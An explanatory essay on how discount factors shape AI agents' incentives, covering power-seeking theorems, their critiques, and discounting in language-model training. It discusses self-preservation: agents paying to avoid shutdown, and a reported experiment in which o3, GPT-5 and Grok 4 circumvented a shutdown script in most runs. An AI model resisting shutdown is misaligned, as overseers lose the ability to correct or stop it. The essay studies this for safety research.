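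Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues (2017), in *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AIμ Implementation*, simulated agents that could take 4 units of reward immediately or collect 1,000 by waiting six steps. With power discounting at β = 1.01, the agent took the small reward for about 100 steps, then alternated between the two, and finally went for the large one every time. A hyperbolic agent with k = 1.8 never went for the large reward, because at every step it planned to take the small one once more before doing so.

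Both runs illustrate the theory, but the reported settings do not explain the agents' behaviour. At k = 1.8, a reward of 1,000 six steps away is worth about 85, so an accurate planner would have pursued it immediately. The power discounter should also have been far-sighted within its first few steps. The agents planned by sampling possible futures, and part of their behaviour most likely came from errors in this approximate search or from a setting different from the one reported.

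Sozou's own agent is also consistent. Its weights are hyperbolic because it doesn't know its hazard, and each period it survives is evidence that the hazard is low. After s periods, the hazard it expects has fallen from k to k/(1 + ks). In the earlier example, k starts at 0.1, and the measure costs 6 and brings 10 ten periods later. Once the agent has survived 50 periods, its k is 0.1/6, or about 0.017, and the benefit is worth 10/1.17, or about 8.6. At the start, the agent refused to buy the measure immediately but planned to buy it at period 50, and it follows that plan.

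Dasgupta and Maskin, in *Uncertainty and Hyperbolic Discounting*, use this point to argue against explaining the Christmas savers with Sozou's model. His agent becomes more patient as the date approaches, whereas the savers become less patient. Dasgupta and Maskin trace the confusion to two uses of the term "hyperbolic discounting". Sozou compares two choices made today, one about the near future and one about the distant future, whereas the savers make a single choice twice. In a simulated investment task, Schultheis and colleagues found the pattern that Sozou's model implies. Their agent spent its income at first, then began to invest it after surviving for a while.

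Dasgupta and Maskin offer another explanation for the savers' kind of reversal. A reward may arrive earlier than expected, and this possibility adds most to the appeal of the larger, later reward. As time passes and nothing arrives, that advantage shrinks until the smaller, sooner reward becomes the better choice. An animal benefits from switching at that point, so a reversal does not prove that an agent's preferences are defective. Hyperbolic weights also do not prove that an agent will reverse. Halevy (2005), in *Diminishing Impatience*, observes that all the human experiments he knew of took place at a single point in time, so they could not show anyone changing their mind. Hyperbolic curves fitted to language models from one round of questions have the same limitation.

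### Building a hyperbolic agent

The usual methods for learning values depend on γ being constant, because they compute the value of one state from the value of the next by multiplying by the same γ each time. Fedus and colleagues found a way to keep these methods and still get hyperbolic weights. If one averages γ^(kt) over all values of γ between 0 and 1, the result is

∫₀¹ γ^(kt) dγ = 1/(1 + kt)

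A hyperbolic discounter is thus a mix of exponential discounters, some short-sighted and some far-sighted. The network learned many Q-values for each action, each using its own discount factor γ to estimate the discounted return that follows the action. A weighted sum of these Q-values approximated the hyperbolic value, and the agent chose the action with the highest sum.

The first test of the method used Pathworld, where the agent makes a single choice among several paths. Path i is i² steps long and ends in a reward of i. A hidden hazard, drawn afresh each time from an exponential prior with k = 0.05, may kill the agent on the way. The hyperbolic agent's estimates of the paths' values had a mean squared error of 0.002, against 0.57 or more for agents with a single γ. The agent with γ = 0.975 picked the best path but misjudged the value of the others. This test favoured the hyperbolic agent,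 since its prior matched the distribution that produced the hazards. When the hazards came from a uniform distribution with the same average, the hyperbolic agent's error was 0.235, only slightly below the 0.266 of the agent with γ = 0.975.

The hyperbolic agent beat Rainbow, a strong standard agent, on 14 of 19 Atari games. Fedus and colleagues then ran a version that learned the same set of Q-values but acted only on those for a single γ, and it did nearly as well. The improvement came from learning over several horizons at once, and acting on hyperbolic values added no significant benefit. The work shows that a designer can build hyperbolic discounting into a game-playing agent, but it gives no reason to expect that training with a single γ would produce it.

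### When the discounting is the danger

Most of these calculations came out the same whether the weights came from risk or from a preference for earlier rewards, but the source matters once the agent can buy protection.

Halevy separates pure time preference from hazard. An agent's discount rate at any time is the sum of the two, and its choices between sooner and later rewards reveal only that sum to an observer. Each agent in the next table gives a reward t periods away the overall weight 0.99ᵗ. The γ in the first column covers only pure time preference.

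| γ from pure time preference | Hazard per period | Future with the hazard | Future without it | Most it would pay to remove the hazard for ever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | none | 99v | 99v | nothing |
| 0.995 | 0.50% | 99v | 199v | 100v |
| 0.999 | 0.90% | 99v | 999v | 900v |
| 0.9999 | 0.99% | 99v | 9,999v | 9,900v |
| 1 | 1% | 99v | no limit | no limit |

No choice between delayed rewards would tell these agents apart, yet what they would pay for safety ranges from nothing to any finite sum. If an agent discounts only because it believes itself in danger, paying to lower the hazard lowers the discounting along with it, and the future it is buying grows as it pays. Its discounting imposes no cap. Pure time preference stays the same whatever the agent buys, and so it does impose one. (That holds for the exponential kind. Halevy proves that an agent which updates its beliefs correctly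 is time-consistent if and only if its pure time preference is exponential, whatever the hazard does.)

An agent that does not know its hazard has even more reason to want permanent protection. Without pure time preference, permanently halving a known hazard of 1% is worth 100v. For Sozou's agent, whose unknown hazard averages 1%, the value of halving it has no upper limit, because the hazard may already be tiny, and halving a tiny hazard greatly extends expected life. Complete safety for a single period is still worth only v to this agent, as it is at every known hazard.

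The agent must also be able to remove the risk that causes the discounting. Cavatorta and Groom (2019) treat doubt about whether a promised payoff will arrive as a separate source of discounting, added to pure time preference. Such doubt need not concern the agent's own survival. In an example from Dasgupta and Maskin, a blackbird waits for raspberries to ripen while a flock of crows may eat them first, and making the blackbird safer would not save the berries. Likewise, an AI system may discount a distant reward because its operators could cancel the project. Disabling its off-switch would not remove that risk, and whatever risk remains limits its spending just as pure time preference does.

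One way to test why an agent discounts the future is to change the risk it faces and see whether its patience changes. If it starts to favour later rewards once it has good evidence that nobody will shut it down, at least part of its short-sightedness came from the risk. Making shutdown more likely would shorten such an agent's outlook, but it would also give the agent more reason to spend resources on preventing it.

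## How the discount factor changes the incentive to survive and gather resources

The calculations so far assumed an agent that gets more reward while it is running. That depends on its goal, since an agent that got its highest reward from being off would give up some reward now to be shut down. Several theorems are meant to show that, for most goals, an optimal agent does better by staying on and keeping its options open. Some hold at every γ, and others only in the limit as γ goes to 1.

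### Power as average optimal value

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. Their agent moves among a finite number of states and collects a reward that depends only on the state it is in. For a given reward function R, the optimal value V*(s, γ) is the highest discounted return the agent can get starting from state s. Turner and colleagues average this over many reward functions and make two corrections:

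POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average of [V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Subtracting R(s) removes the current state's reward, which the agent can no longer influence. The factor (1 − γ)/γ keeps the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

Suppose each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1. Shutdown is a state that the agent can never leave, so it receives the same reward forever. The POWER of that state is 1/2, the average of one draw. If the agent can settle in either of two end states, it picks the better one, so its POWER is 2/3, the average of the higher of two draws. Both figures are the same at every γ. POWER can even fall as γ rises. If the agent can remain in one of two states but has to leave the other after each visit, its POWER drops from 0.67 at γ = 0 to 0.58 at γ = 1, because an agent that looks only one step ahead is unaffected by having to leave later.

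The correction factor removes the effect of the effective horizon, which determines how much reward an agent would give up to avoid shutdown. Without the factor, having the two end states open is worth on average 1.5 units of reward more than shutdown at γ = 0.9, 16.5 units more at γ = 0.99 and about 167 units more at γ = 0.999. We can get the direction of the incentive from the theorems, but we need the effective horizon to calculate its size.

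### What the theorems establish as γ rises

Here, "most" refers to the possible ways of shuffling any given assignment of rewards among the states. If the futures reachable from one state include a relabelled copy of those reachable from another, then at least as many shuffles give the first state more POWER as give the second state more. Turner and colleagues also prove that an action that keeps more options open in this sense is optimal under at least as many shuffles as the alternative. Both results hold for every γ from 0 to 1, but they require an exact symmetry between the two sets of futures, which Turner and colleagues admit is hard to satisfy.

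Turner and colleagues' results for γ = 1 apply much more widely. An agent that maximises its average reward per step ignores whatever happens on the way, so only the states or cycles in which it can end up matter. Shutdown is one such state among many, and under most shuffles of rewards among states, another is better. In Pac-Man, for instance, the player can reach thousands of end states by staying alive and only one by walking into the nearest ghost. POWER changes continuously with γ, so an action that strictly increases it at γ = 1 also does so at values close to 1. They leave proving the same for the probability that an action is optimal to future work. They conjecture that agents with γ close to 1 tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others.

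A small example, which is not in their paper, fills in the values between. An agent can shut down now or enter a corridor of d steps that leads to nine end states, where it can stay in whichever it likes best. All rewards are again random numbers between 0 and 1. Multiplied by 1 − γ, the return from shutdown is a single draw, and the return from staying on is a weighted average of the corridor rewards and the best of the nine end rewards. A draw falls below a number x between 0 and 1 with probability x, so the probability that staying on is optimal equals the mean of that weighted average:

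½(1 − γ^d) + 0.9γ^d = 0.5 + 0.4γ^d

| γ | Corridor of 1 step | Corridor of 10 steps | Corridor of 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 70% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.9 | 86% | 64% | 50% |
| 0.99 | 90% | 86% | 65% |
| 0.999 | 90% | 90% | 86% |
| Limit as γ goes to 1 | 90% | 90% | 90% |

If the options are one step away, even an impatient agent usually does better to stay on. If they are 100 steps away, an agent with γ = 0.9 is about as likely to do better by shutting down as by staying on. For some reward functions, most of the ways of shuffling the rewards among states that make a difference even favour shutdown. One example has a corridor of ten steps before the options, with a penalty of −1 on one state and 0 on all the others. Ten of the shuffles place the penalty in the corridor and favour shutdown at any γ below 1, one places it on shutdown and favours staying on, and the rest make no difference.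 The theorem for all γ does not rule this out, because the corridor breaks the symmetry it relies on.

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) uses finite decision trees without discounting and assigns utility only to final outcomes. It argues that results of this kind are more likely to predict behaviour if agents have a chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power.

### Goals that fit the training

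Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, consider only goals compatible with training, because training does not pick a goal at random from all possible reward functions. A reward function is compatible if the agent's behaviour in training was optimal for it. In the game CoinRun, the coin was always at the end of the level during training, so "reach the coin" and "reach the end" were both compatible goals. An agent that learned the second goal runs past a coin placed elsewhere.

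They then put the agent in a new situation, where one action shuts it down and the others lead only to states it never visited in training. Swapping the rewards of two unvisited states produces another goal that fits the training equally well. In a goal that favours shutdown, the shutdown state's reward can therefore be swapped with that of a recurrent state, which the agent can keep returning to. The agent collects the shutdown state's reward only once, but the recurrent state's reward on every visit. If γ is high enough for the discounted visits to add up to more than one, the new goal favours staying on. With n such recurrent states, every goal that favours shutdown has n counterparts that favour avoiding it, so avoidance is optimal for at least n/(n + 1) of the compatible goals.

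As γ rises, more distant states pass the threshold and n grows. A state that is r steps away, and in which the agent can then remain, passes if γ^(r − 1)/(1 − γ) > 1. At γ = 0.5 only states one step away pass, at γ = 0.9 states up to 22 steps away pass, and at γ = 0.99 states up to 459 steps away pass. If there is one such state at each distance, the share of goals that favour avoiding shutdown is at least 50%, 96% and 99.8% respectively. Most of this increase has occurred by γ = 0.9, which would still count as impatient.

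These figures depend heavily on the assumption that the agent receives the shutdown state's reward only once. In Turner and colleagues' model, the agent also receives it at every later step, and the swap would then work only for states a single step away for any γ below 1. Krakovna and Kramar also assume that rewards are never negative, that the agent has learned a goal, and that training selects one of the compatible goals at random.

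### Thorstad's objections

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) disputes what the proofs imply about real systems, not the proofs themselves. He asks whether they support the claim that AI agents are likely to seek enough power to permanently disempower humanity. Turner and colleagues define power as being in a good position to achieve one's goals, and an agent could want that in order to benefit humanity or save the whales. An agent also doesn't need to take everything to keep its options open. Thorstad cites the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who argues that disempowering people might close off options, since it would leave fewer agents to interact with.

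His second objection replaces the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that the agent can wander through but never leave. If the network is big enough, the theorem implies that at every γ, most reward functions favour entering Dreamland at least as much as staying outside. In the corridor example, as γ approaches 1, replacing the single shutdown state with 91 dream states would cut the share of reward functions that favour staying out from 90% to 9%. Developers could easily make agents harmless if agents behaved like this. But if a capable agent would instead see that the dream states are much alike, the number of states was never a good guide to its behaviour. The objection seems right to me as far as counting goes, because the percentages depend on how finely the modeller divides the world into states.

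Thorstad's third objection is that an agent acts on the values it has, not on shuffled versions of them. Someone who would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her could have had the opposite preference, but a normal upbringing makes that very unlikely. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, he makes the same point against Krakovna and Kramar. An agent that has learned not to steal garden snakes is unlikely to steal an albino snake just because it has never seen one, so goals that fit the training equally well are not equally probable.

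Both sets of theorists had already acknowledged this weakness. Turner and colleagues note that some shuffles may be more likely than others and that designers try to specify good rewards. Krakovna and Kramar list the random choice of goal among the assumptions they would like others to relax. A count of goals therefore cannot be used as a probability. But Thorstad's examples assume that the agent has learned what its training was meant to teach, and the CoinRun agent had not.

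*What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024), an earlier and longer version of the critique, adds that the theorems treat agents as clever enough to overpower humanity but too simple to understand the reasons against it. It also covers Benson-Tilsen and Soares's (2015) model of resource gathering, in which an agent divides the universe into regions and adds up utility over a fixed number of steps, without discounting. The agent strips a region of resources whenever the utility it would gain elsewhere exceeds the most it could lose in that region. Thorstad replies that designers could give a large weight to the region where humans live, so that the agent would move resources towards people. A γ below 1 would also weaken the incentive to gather resources wherever the agent has to invest first and benefit later.

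These objections don't depend on γ or affect the conditional claim behind the payment formulas. If an agent's goal gives it more reward for running than for being off, γ determines how much it would give up to keep running and how far ahead it would look for threats.

### Strong time preference as a safety measure

If patience strengthens the incentive to survive, developers might try to build agents without it. *Can time preferences make AI safe?*, a forum post whose writer claims no expertise, proposes an oracle, a system that only answers questions, whose utility drops permanently to zero at a fixed date. Deceiving its operators would take time to plan and longer to produce a benefit, and any benefit after that date would add nothing to the oracle's utility. The oracle might even reveal such slow schemes, because it would have no use for them. It would need to know the time, so the post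 suggests a clock based on a physical process such as radioactive decay. The clock would have to be tamper-proof, because an agent whose utility depended on the clock's reading would gain by slowing it.

A low γ has a similar effect without a fixed date. The table shows three consequences for an agent that earns v per period.

| γ | Loss if shutdown comes at the next step | Permanent rise in income needed to repay 100 periods without income | Improvement in the odds per period needed to justify waiting |
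|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01v | about 10²⁰⁰v | 9,900% |
| 0.5 | 1v | about 10³⁰v | 100% |
| 0.9 | 9v | about 38,000v | 11% |
| 0.99 | 99v | 1.7v | 1% |
| 0.999 | 999v | 0.11v | 0.1% |

The third column supports the proposal. An agent with γ = 0.9 has almost no reason to accept a plan that requires giving up 100 periods of income, whereas an agent with γ = 0.999 would accept it if its income afterwards were 11% higher.

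An impatient agent has no evident reason to make itself patient. It would judge any change to its discounting by its current weights, and by those weights a more patient successor would give up valuable near-term rewards for distant ones worth little. This holds for any constant discount factor γ, but not for hyperbolic discounting. A hyperbolic agent that foresees its own preference reversals should, by its current weights, make its later self more patient.

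Discounting reduces an agent's incentive to avoid shutdown less when the threat is immediate than when it is distant. At γ = 0.9, an agent facing shutdown at the next step stands to lose the equivalent of nine periods of reward, and it would give up any smaller amount of reward to prevent the shutdown quickly. Reducing the loss to a hundredth of one period's reward would require a γ of about 0.01, and such an agent could hardly plan at all. Discounting is more effective at reducing the incentive when resisting shutdown takes many steps.

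An experiment by Schlatter and colleagues, described in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, shows that resisting shutdown may need little foresight. They gave thirteen language models a list of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown script. Three models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, got round the shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs, although only the remaining problems were at stake. An instruction to comply cut this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Thorstad attributes much of the behaviour to unclear instructions, and a separate test with clearer ones eliminated it in three leading models. Under either interpretation, the unfinished task was enough of a motive, and a preference for early rewards would not have removed it.

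Impatience can also favour acting early over waiting. When the odds of success in a one-off gamble improve with time, waiting one more period is worthwhile only if they improve by more than a factor of 1/γ (last column of the table). If the odds improve by 5% per period, an agent with γ = 0.99 waits and one with γ = 0.9 acts now or not at all. The risk that developers will replace the agent or change its goals also favours acting early. But a low γ shrinks the value of later prizes, so many impatient agents would never take the gamble. Those that did would tend to act sooner and with worse odds, which makes failure and detection more likely but gives people less time to prepare. This objection is strongest at intermediate values such as 0.9, because at 0.01 hardly any delayed prize is worth pursuing, and close to 1 the agent loses little by waiting.

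Steep discounting also makes an agent less useful, as Thornley noted. If an assistant with daily steps and γ = 0.99 applied its own discounting to a client's interests, it would choose three dollars for the client today over a hundred in a year. Developers could instead reward it immediately for advice that evaluators expect to work out well. The assistant could then give far-sighted advice while remaining short-sighted about its own reward, but it would be aiming for the evaluators' approval, and its reward would not depend on how the advice turned out. Any γ low enough to rule out slow plans has this problem, because it devalues slow plans to help someone as much as slow plans to deceive them.

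Cullen and colleagues (2026) try to remove the preference for a longer life without making the agent impatient. They train agents in small grid worlds to be neutral about how long a run lasts and to collect as many coins as possible given its length. Thorstad objects that this neutrality can also make an agent miss out on reward. In his example, pressing a button extends a run from two steps to five, and a neutral agent presses it only half the time, however many coins the extra steps would bring. On a job of fixed length, though, the neutral agent loses no reward by being neutral, whereas an impatient agent still neglects late rewards.

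## What the discount factor does during training

Thornley suggests training with a low γ to make an agent impatient, but engineers usually lower γ because it helps the agent learn.

### Why a shorter horizon can help

In *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues study agents that estimate from data how their world works and then plan with that estimate. They prove that when designers judge such an agent by its return at γ = 0.99, it can score higher by planning with a smaller γ. An estimate that is slightly wrong about the next step can be badly wrong about the hundredth, so an agent that plans far ahead relies on the least reliable part of its estimate.

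Arumugam, Abel and colleagues (2018), in *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, restate the bound that Jiang and colleagues proved. Write H for the designers' effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), and K for the shorter horizon that the agent plans with. With probability at least 1 − δ, the agent's loss is no more than

(H − K) × R + 2K² × R × √(ln(2SAM/δ)/(2n))

where R is the largest reward in a step, S and A are the numbers of states and actions, and n is the number of samples of each transition in the data. M is the number of different policies that could turn out to be optimal at the planning γ.

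Statisticians call this a bias-variance trade-off. The first term is the bias, the loss from ignoring later rewards. It equals 90R if the agent plans with γ = 0.9 and the designers use γ = 0.99. The second term is the variance, the loss from noise in the data, and it grows with the square of the planning horizon, K. K² is 100 at γ = 0.9 and 10,000 at γ = 0.99, so with the same amount of data the second term is about 100 times as large at the longer horizon. Because this term shrinks with the square root of the amount of data, the agent would need about 10,000 times as much data to make it equally small.

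M also rises with the planning γ. At γ = 0 the agent compares only immediate rewards, so errors about what happens next cannot change its choice, and M is 1. In random worlds with ten states and two actions, Arumugam and colleagues estimate that M grows gradually to about 20 at γ = 0.99. They also had agents plan with data from 5 to 50 short runs in such worlds. Intermediate values of γ did best, and the best value rose with the amount of data, confirming an earlier finding by Jiang and colleagues. The bound is far more pessimistic. Under the bound, γ = 0 is the best choice until the agent has about 50,000 samples of each transition.

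In *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning*, Amit, Meir and Ciosek (2020) show that lowering γ is equivalent to adding a regulariser in several methods that learn the value of each state from the estimated value of the next. A regulariser is a penalty term used to stop a network from fitting noise. How well lowering γ works for this purpose depends on the data, including how much there is.

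An agent that plans with γ = 0.9 because data are scarce will give up as little to reduce far-future risk as one whose designers wanted it to be impatient. But short-sightedness due to scarce data is likely to be temporary, since designers who judge results at γ = 0.99 have a reason to raise the planning γ whenever the agent's knowledge improves.

A single training run can use several discount factors. In *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, Yeo, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained a language model on maths problems with a reward for correct answers and a penalty for repetition. The penalty worked best with a low γ, which concentrated it on the repeated words, and the reward with a high γ, which let credit reach useful steps early in the reasoning. Neither value is a better measure of the model's time preference than the other.

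γ did leave a mark on the model's behaviour, however. When Yeo and colleagues lowered it for the correctness reward, the model quickly abandoned approaches that did not lead straight to an answer, and its results got worse. They suggest that too few of the steps before the answer were earning credit. A low γ can therefore train a habit that resembles impatience, at least towards lines of reasoning within a single response.

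### When a discount makes no difference

A γ below 1 does not necessarily make an agent's behaviour more short-sighted. In 1962 the mathematician David Blackwell defined a strong form of optimality that a policy has if it is optimal at every γ sufficiently close to 1. In *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025) apply this idea to tasks of limited length with a single reward for success. They prove that if the agent has finitely many policies to choose from, the set of best policies stops changing once γ exceeds a threshold below 1, called the Blackwell discount factor.

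One of their examples compares three policies, illustrated here with made-up numbers. The first policy reaches the goal at step 2, but only 90% of the time. The other two always reach it, at step 3 or step 4. The faster one takes the fourth step in half of its runs, and the slower one in 80%. The risky policy is worth 0.9γ and the faster safe policy 0.5γ² + 0.5γ³, so the risky policy is best when γ is below about 0.93, and the faster safe policy is best when γ is between about 0.93 and 1. At γ = 1, the two safe policies tie. An agent with a γ between about 0.93 and 1 therefore uses speed only to choose between equally reliable policies.

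Ayoub and colleagues derive the general rule by expanding the value of a policy around γ = 1. If p is the probability of success and L the average length of a successful attempt, the value is approximately

p × (1 − (1 − γ)(L − 1))

When γ is close to 1, training therefore prioritizes raising the success rate over finishing in fewer steps. With γ = 0.9999, 100 extra steps are worthwhile if they raise the success rate by more than about 1% of its current value. How close γ has to be to 1 depends on the maximum length of the task. For a limit of 1,000 steps, the error in this formula is at most 0.005 at γ = 0.9999, but it could be as large as 0.5 at γ = 0.999.

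The same kind of threshold applies to an agent deciding whether to buy safety. The most it would pay to remove a 1% hazard permanently keeps rising as γ approaches 1, but its decision at any given price changes only once. By the payment formula for exponential discounting, an agent offered permanent protection for 500v refuses if γ is below about 0.998 and accepts if it is above, so at this price an agent with γ = 0.999 makes the same choice as one that does not discount.

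The threshold for γ depends on the offer and may be much closer to 1. An agent that can have one unit of reward now or two units later will wait ten steps if its γ is above 0.933, 100 steps if it is above 0.9931, and 1,000 steps if it is above 0.9993. No γ below 1 is high enough for every problem. A γ of 0.999 may have no visible effect on tasks of ordinary length but still determine how the agent treats a danger 100,000 steps away.

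### From steps to minutes: OpenAI Five

OpenAI (2018) published the figures for converting γ into clock time for OpenAI Five, a team of five neural networks that had begun to beat amateur teams at the video game Dota 2. The game ran at 30 frames a second and the networks observed every fourth frame, so they took 7.5 steps a second, or about 20,000 in an average 45-minute game.

During one training run, OpenAI raised the discount factor γ from 0.998 to 0.9997. The half-life of a reward, the delay that halves its weight, is ln 2/(−ln γ) steps, so it rose from 346 steps to 2,310. At 7.5 steps a second, these match the 46 seconds and five minutes that OpenAI reports. The table also gives the half-lives for agents that act once a minute or once a day.

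| γ | Half-life in steps | At 7.5 steps a second | At one step a minute | At one step a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 69 | 9 seconds | 1.1 hours | 69 days |
| 0.998 | 346 | 46 seconds | 5.8 hours | 11 months |
| 0.9997 | 2,310 | 5 minutes | 39 hours | 6.3 years |

A five-minute half-life was long for its time. OpenAI mentions that the longest half-life in the paper on Rainbow, the Atari agent, was 4.4 seconds. But even with a γ of 0.9997, which gives the five-minute half-life, the final result of a 45-minute game has only 0.2% of its full weight at the start.

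OpenAI Five nevertheless gave up gold early on to attack towers and gain control of the map, much as professional players do. OpenAI took this as a sign that the system was optimising over a long horizon. The reward probably helped too, because it consisted mostly of quantities that change throughout the game, such as a hero's wealth, kills and deaths. If these rewards go up whenever a team is on course to win, an agent can play for the win without looking ahead to the end of the game. An earlier version for one-on-one games learned about ten times more slowly when OpenAI rewarded it only for winning or losing, and it ended up less skilled. Someone who inferred γ from OpenAI Five's play could therefore easily have overestimated it.

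### Why language models usually train without a discount

Researchers usually train language models with γ = 1 and rarely try other values. Yang and colleagues point out that γ = 1 is mathematically sound because a response of limited length has a finite return even without a discount.

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a popular training method, does not allow for a discount. The model attempts the same task several times, and the training code compares each attempt's reward with the group's average. In *GEM*, Liu, Sims and colleagues (2025) explain that when developers apply GRPO to a task with many turns, such as a game, it treats the whole interaction as one action, which effectively fixes γ at 1. They regard this as a weakness because the model then has no incentive to solve a problem quickly.

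Developers who want short answers usually keep γ at 1 and change the reward. Some methods that Yang and colleagues describe subtract a penalty that grows with the length of the response. Another gives no reward to a response that exceeds a token limit, and lowers the limit as training proceeds. Extra steps can therefore reduce the model's reward even when γ is 1.

### What happens when researchers lower γ

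Ayoub and colleagues used discounting to shorten the reasoning of language models. They multiplied the reward for a correct answer by γ once for each token of reasoning. They did not count tokens in the final answer towards the discount, and they did not discount a separate reward for correct formatting. The table compares models trained with and without the discount, tested on school maths problems (GSM8K) and harder ones (MATH).

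| Test and model | Average tokens at γ = 1 | Average tokens with discount | Accuracy at γ = 1 | Accuracy with discount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Qwen2.5 7B | 218 | 170 | 91.1% | 91.1% |
| GSM8K, Llama 3 8B | 125 | 109 | 80.9% | 81.1% |
| MATH, Qwen2.5 7B | 491 | 385 | 64.8% | 64.6% |
| MATH, Llama 3 8B | 328 | 258 | 24.5% | 24.8% |

On GSM8K, answers became 22% shorter for Qwen2.5 7B and 13% shorter for Llama 3 8B, with no significant change in accuracy. Accuracy held steady partly because Ayoub and colleagues chose γ from the values that kept training accuracy at least as high as without a discount. Of those, they reported the one with the shortest responses. In their tests on another model, smaller values of γ kept shortening the responses but could lower accuracy.

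They also took several precautions. When they discounted the whole response, accuracy on GSM8K dropped by half a point to one point, because the model sometimes left out formatting tags or dropped zeros from long numbers. They added a penalty for changing too quickly, since a model trained to be brief can learn to stop early and lose its ability to reason. Shorter responses also provide less training data, so they gave the discounted models more attempts where this mattered.

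Liu and colleagues tested different values of γ on a game in which a small language model, Qwen3-1.7B, guessed a number between 1 and 50. After each guess, the model learned whether the number was higher or lower. The best strategy is binary search, which halves the remaining range each time and takes about 5.6 turns, they estimate. With smaller values of γ, the model needed fewer turns, approaching this figure. Discounting worked as intended in this game because the fastest strategy was also a reliable one.

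In longer tasks, a discount can greatly reduce performance. In *ProCredit*, Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained models on AppWorld, a simulated set of apps in which an agent carries out requests such as changing one alarm and switching off the others. Their method runs the task's acceptance checks after every turn and rewards the model for each improvement. The table shows the percentage of test tasks completed with and without a discount, for this method and for GiGPO, a rival method that uses the same progress rewards. The figures are averages over three training runs, with the standard deviation.

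| Method and γ | 4B model | 9B model | 35B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProCredit, γ = 1 | 71.5 ± 0.5 | 78.2 ± 2.6 | 78.7 ± 0.9 |
| ProCredit, γ = 0.95 | 68.5 ± 2.5 | 68.2 ± 5.7 | 65.1 ± 7.4 |
| GiGPO, γ = 1 | 64.7 ± 5.1 | 75.3 ± 2.0 | 74.4 ± 5.2 |
| GiGPO, γ = 0.95 | 64.5 ± 3.8 | 69.8 ± 2.2 | 57.0 ± 3.3 |

With ProCredit, raising γ from 0.95 to 1 increased task completion by about 3 points for the 4B model, 10 for the next larger model and 13 for the largest. The 4B model's gain is about as large as the variation between runs, but the larger models' gains are well beyond it. GiGPO shows the same pattern.

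Ma and colleagues attribute the loss to what they call a length tax. Adding a turn that changes nothing delays all later rewards by one turn, which reduces the credit earlier turns receive for them by 1 − γ, or 5% here. The shortest attempt had the highest average credit in more than 90% of groups where every attempt succeeded. When they recalculated the credit for the same attempts with γ = 1, this happened in 5% to 16% of groups.

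With the discount, the models learned to take fewer turns and skipped some that they needed. On the hardest tasks, the 9B model used 24 turns instead of 31, and its success rate fell from 19% to 10%. Its success rate also fell from 79% to 65% on medium tasks and from 95% to 89% on easy ones. The 4B model's success rate fell less, by about five percentage points on medium tasks and two on hard ones.

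Blackwell's threshold helps to explain why Ayoub and colleagues could shorten responses without losing accuracy while Ma and colleagues could not. Ayoub and colleagues adjusted γ until accuracy was about to fall. Ma and colleagues used GiGPO's default of 0.95, which has an effective horizon of only 20 turns, too short for many of the tasks. Their comparison is strong evidence against γ = 0.95 in tasks of this length, but they did not test 0.99 or 0.999. The size of a step also matters, because the same rate of discounting gives a γ much closer to 1 when steps are smaller. If a turn has 200 tokens, a γ of 0.95 per turn is equivalent to about 0.9997 per token.

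### A charge on length

When the only reward comes at the end, a γ below 1 reduces that reward with each step the model takes to earn it. This creates a kind of impatience about tokens or turns rather than calendar time. A model needs about as many tokens to recommend an investment that pays out next year as one that pays out in thirty years. If evaluators score the recommendation at the end of the response, a low γ encourages the model to be brief but doesn't directly push it toward either investment. Training impatient agents with a time-discounted reward, as Thornley suggests, would therefore require tasks that make the model choose between rewards that arrive at different times, not just a lower γ.

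Within a task, discounting can still discourage an agent from protecting itself. Suppose an agent in a setting like AppWorld earns one reward at the end and could take five extra turns to make sure that nobody interrupts it. At γ = 0.95, the delay would reduce the discounted reward by 23%, so the detour would be worthwhile only if the chance of an interruption were above 23%. At γ = 1, any chance of an interruption would justify the detour, as long as it left enough turns to finish the task and carried no separate penalty.

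Most language-model training does not discount future rewards, so a model usually has no training discount it could adopt to limit its concern for the future. If the training objective limits that concern at all, the limit has to come from something else, such as the end of the episode.

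## What the end of a training episode hides from the agent

The end of an episode acts like a discount function with a sharp edge: rewards up to step H count in full, and later rewards count for nothing. Suppose the agent with the 1% hazard weighs its future this way. If it earns v in every step it survives, the episode is worth Hv without the hazard, and the hazard reduces the expected reward of step t to (1 − h)^t × v. The largest share s of its income that the agent would give up to be safe leaves it exactly as well off as it was with the danger:

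(1 − s) × H = (1 − h) + (1 − h)² + … + (1 − h)^H

Solving for s gives

s = 1 − (1/H) × [(1 − h) + (1 − h)² + … + (1 − h)^H]

The table compares this agent with an exponential discounter whose effective horizon is also H, at a hazard of 1% per step.

| H | Share of income, episode of H steps | Share of income, exponential discounter | Largest single payment, episode | Largest single payment, exponential discounter |
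|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5% | 9% | 0.5v | 0.8v |
| 100 | 37% | 50% | 37v | 50v |
| 1,000 | 90% | 91% | 901v | 909v |
| 10,000 | 99% | 99% | 9,901v | 9,901v |

In a short episode, the agent would give up little more than half as much as the exponential discounter to reduce a hazard. A hazard reduces distant rewards the most, and the exponential discounter gives those rewards more weight. At γ = 0.99, the weighted average distance to its future rewards is 100 steps, compared with 50.5 steps for the agent in a 100-step episode. In a long episode the difference disappears, because both agents expect to lose nearly everything to the hazard.

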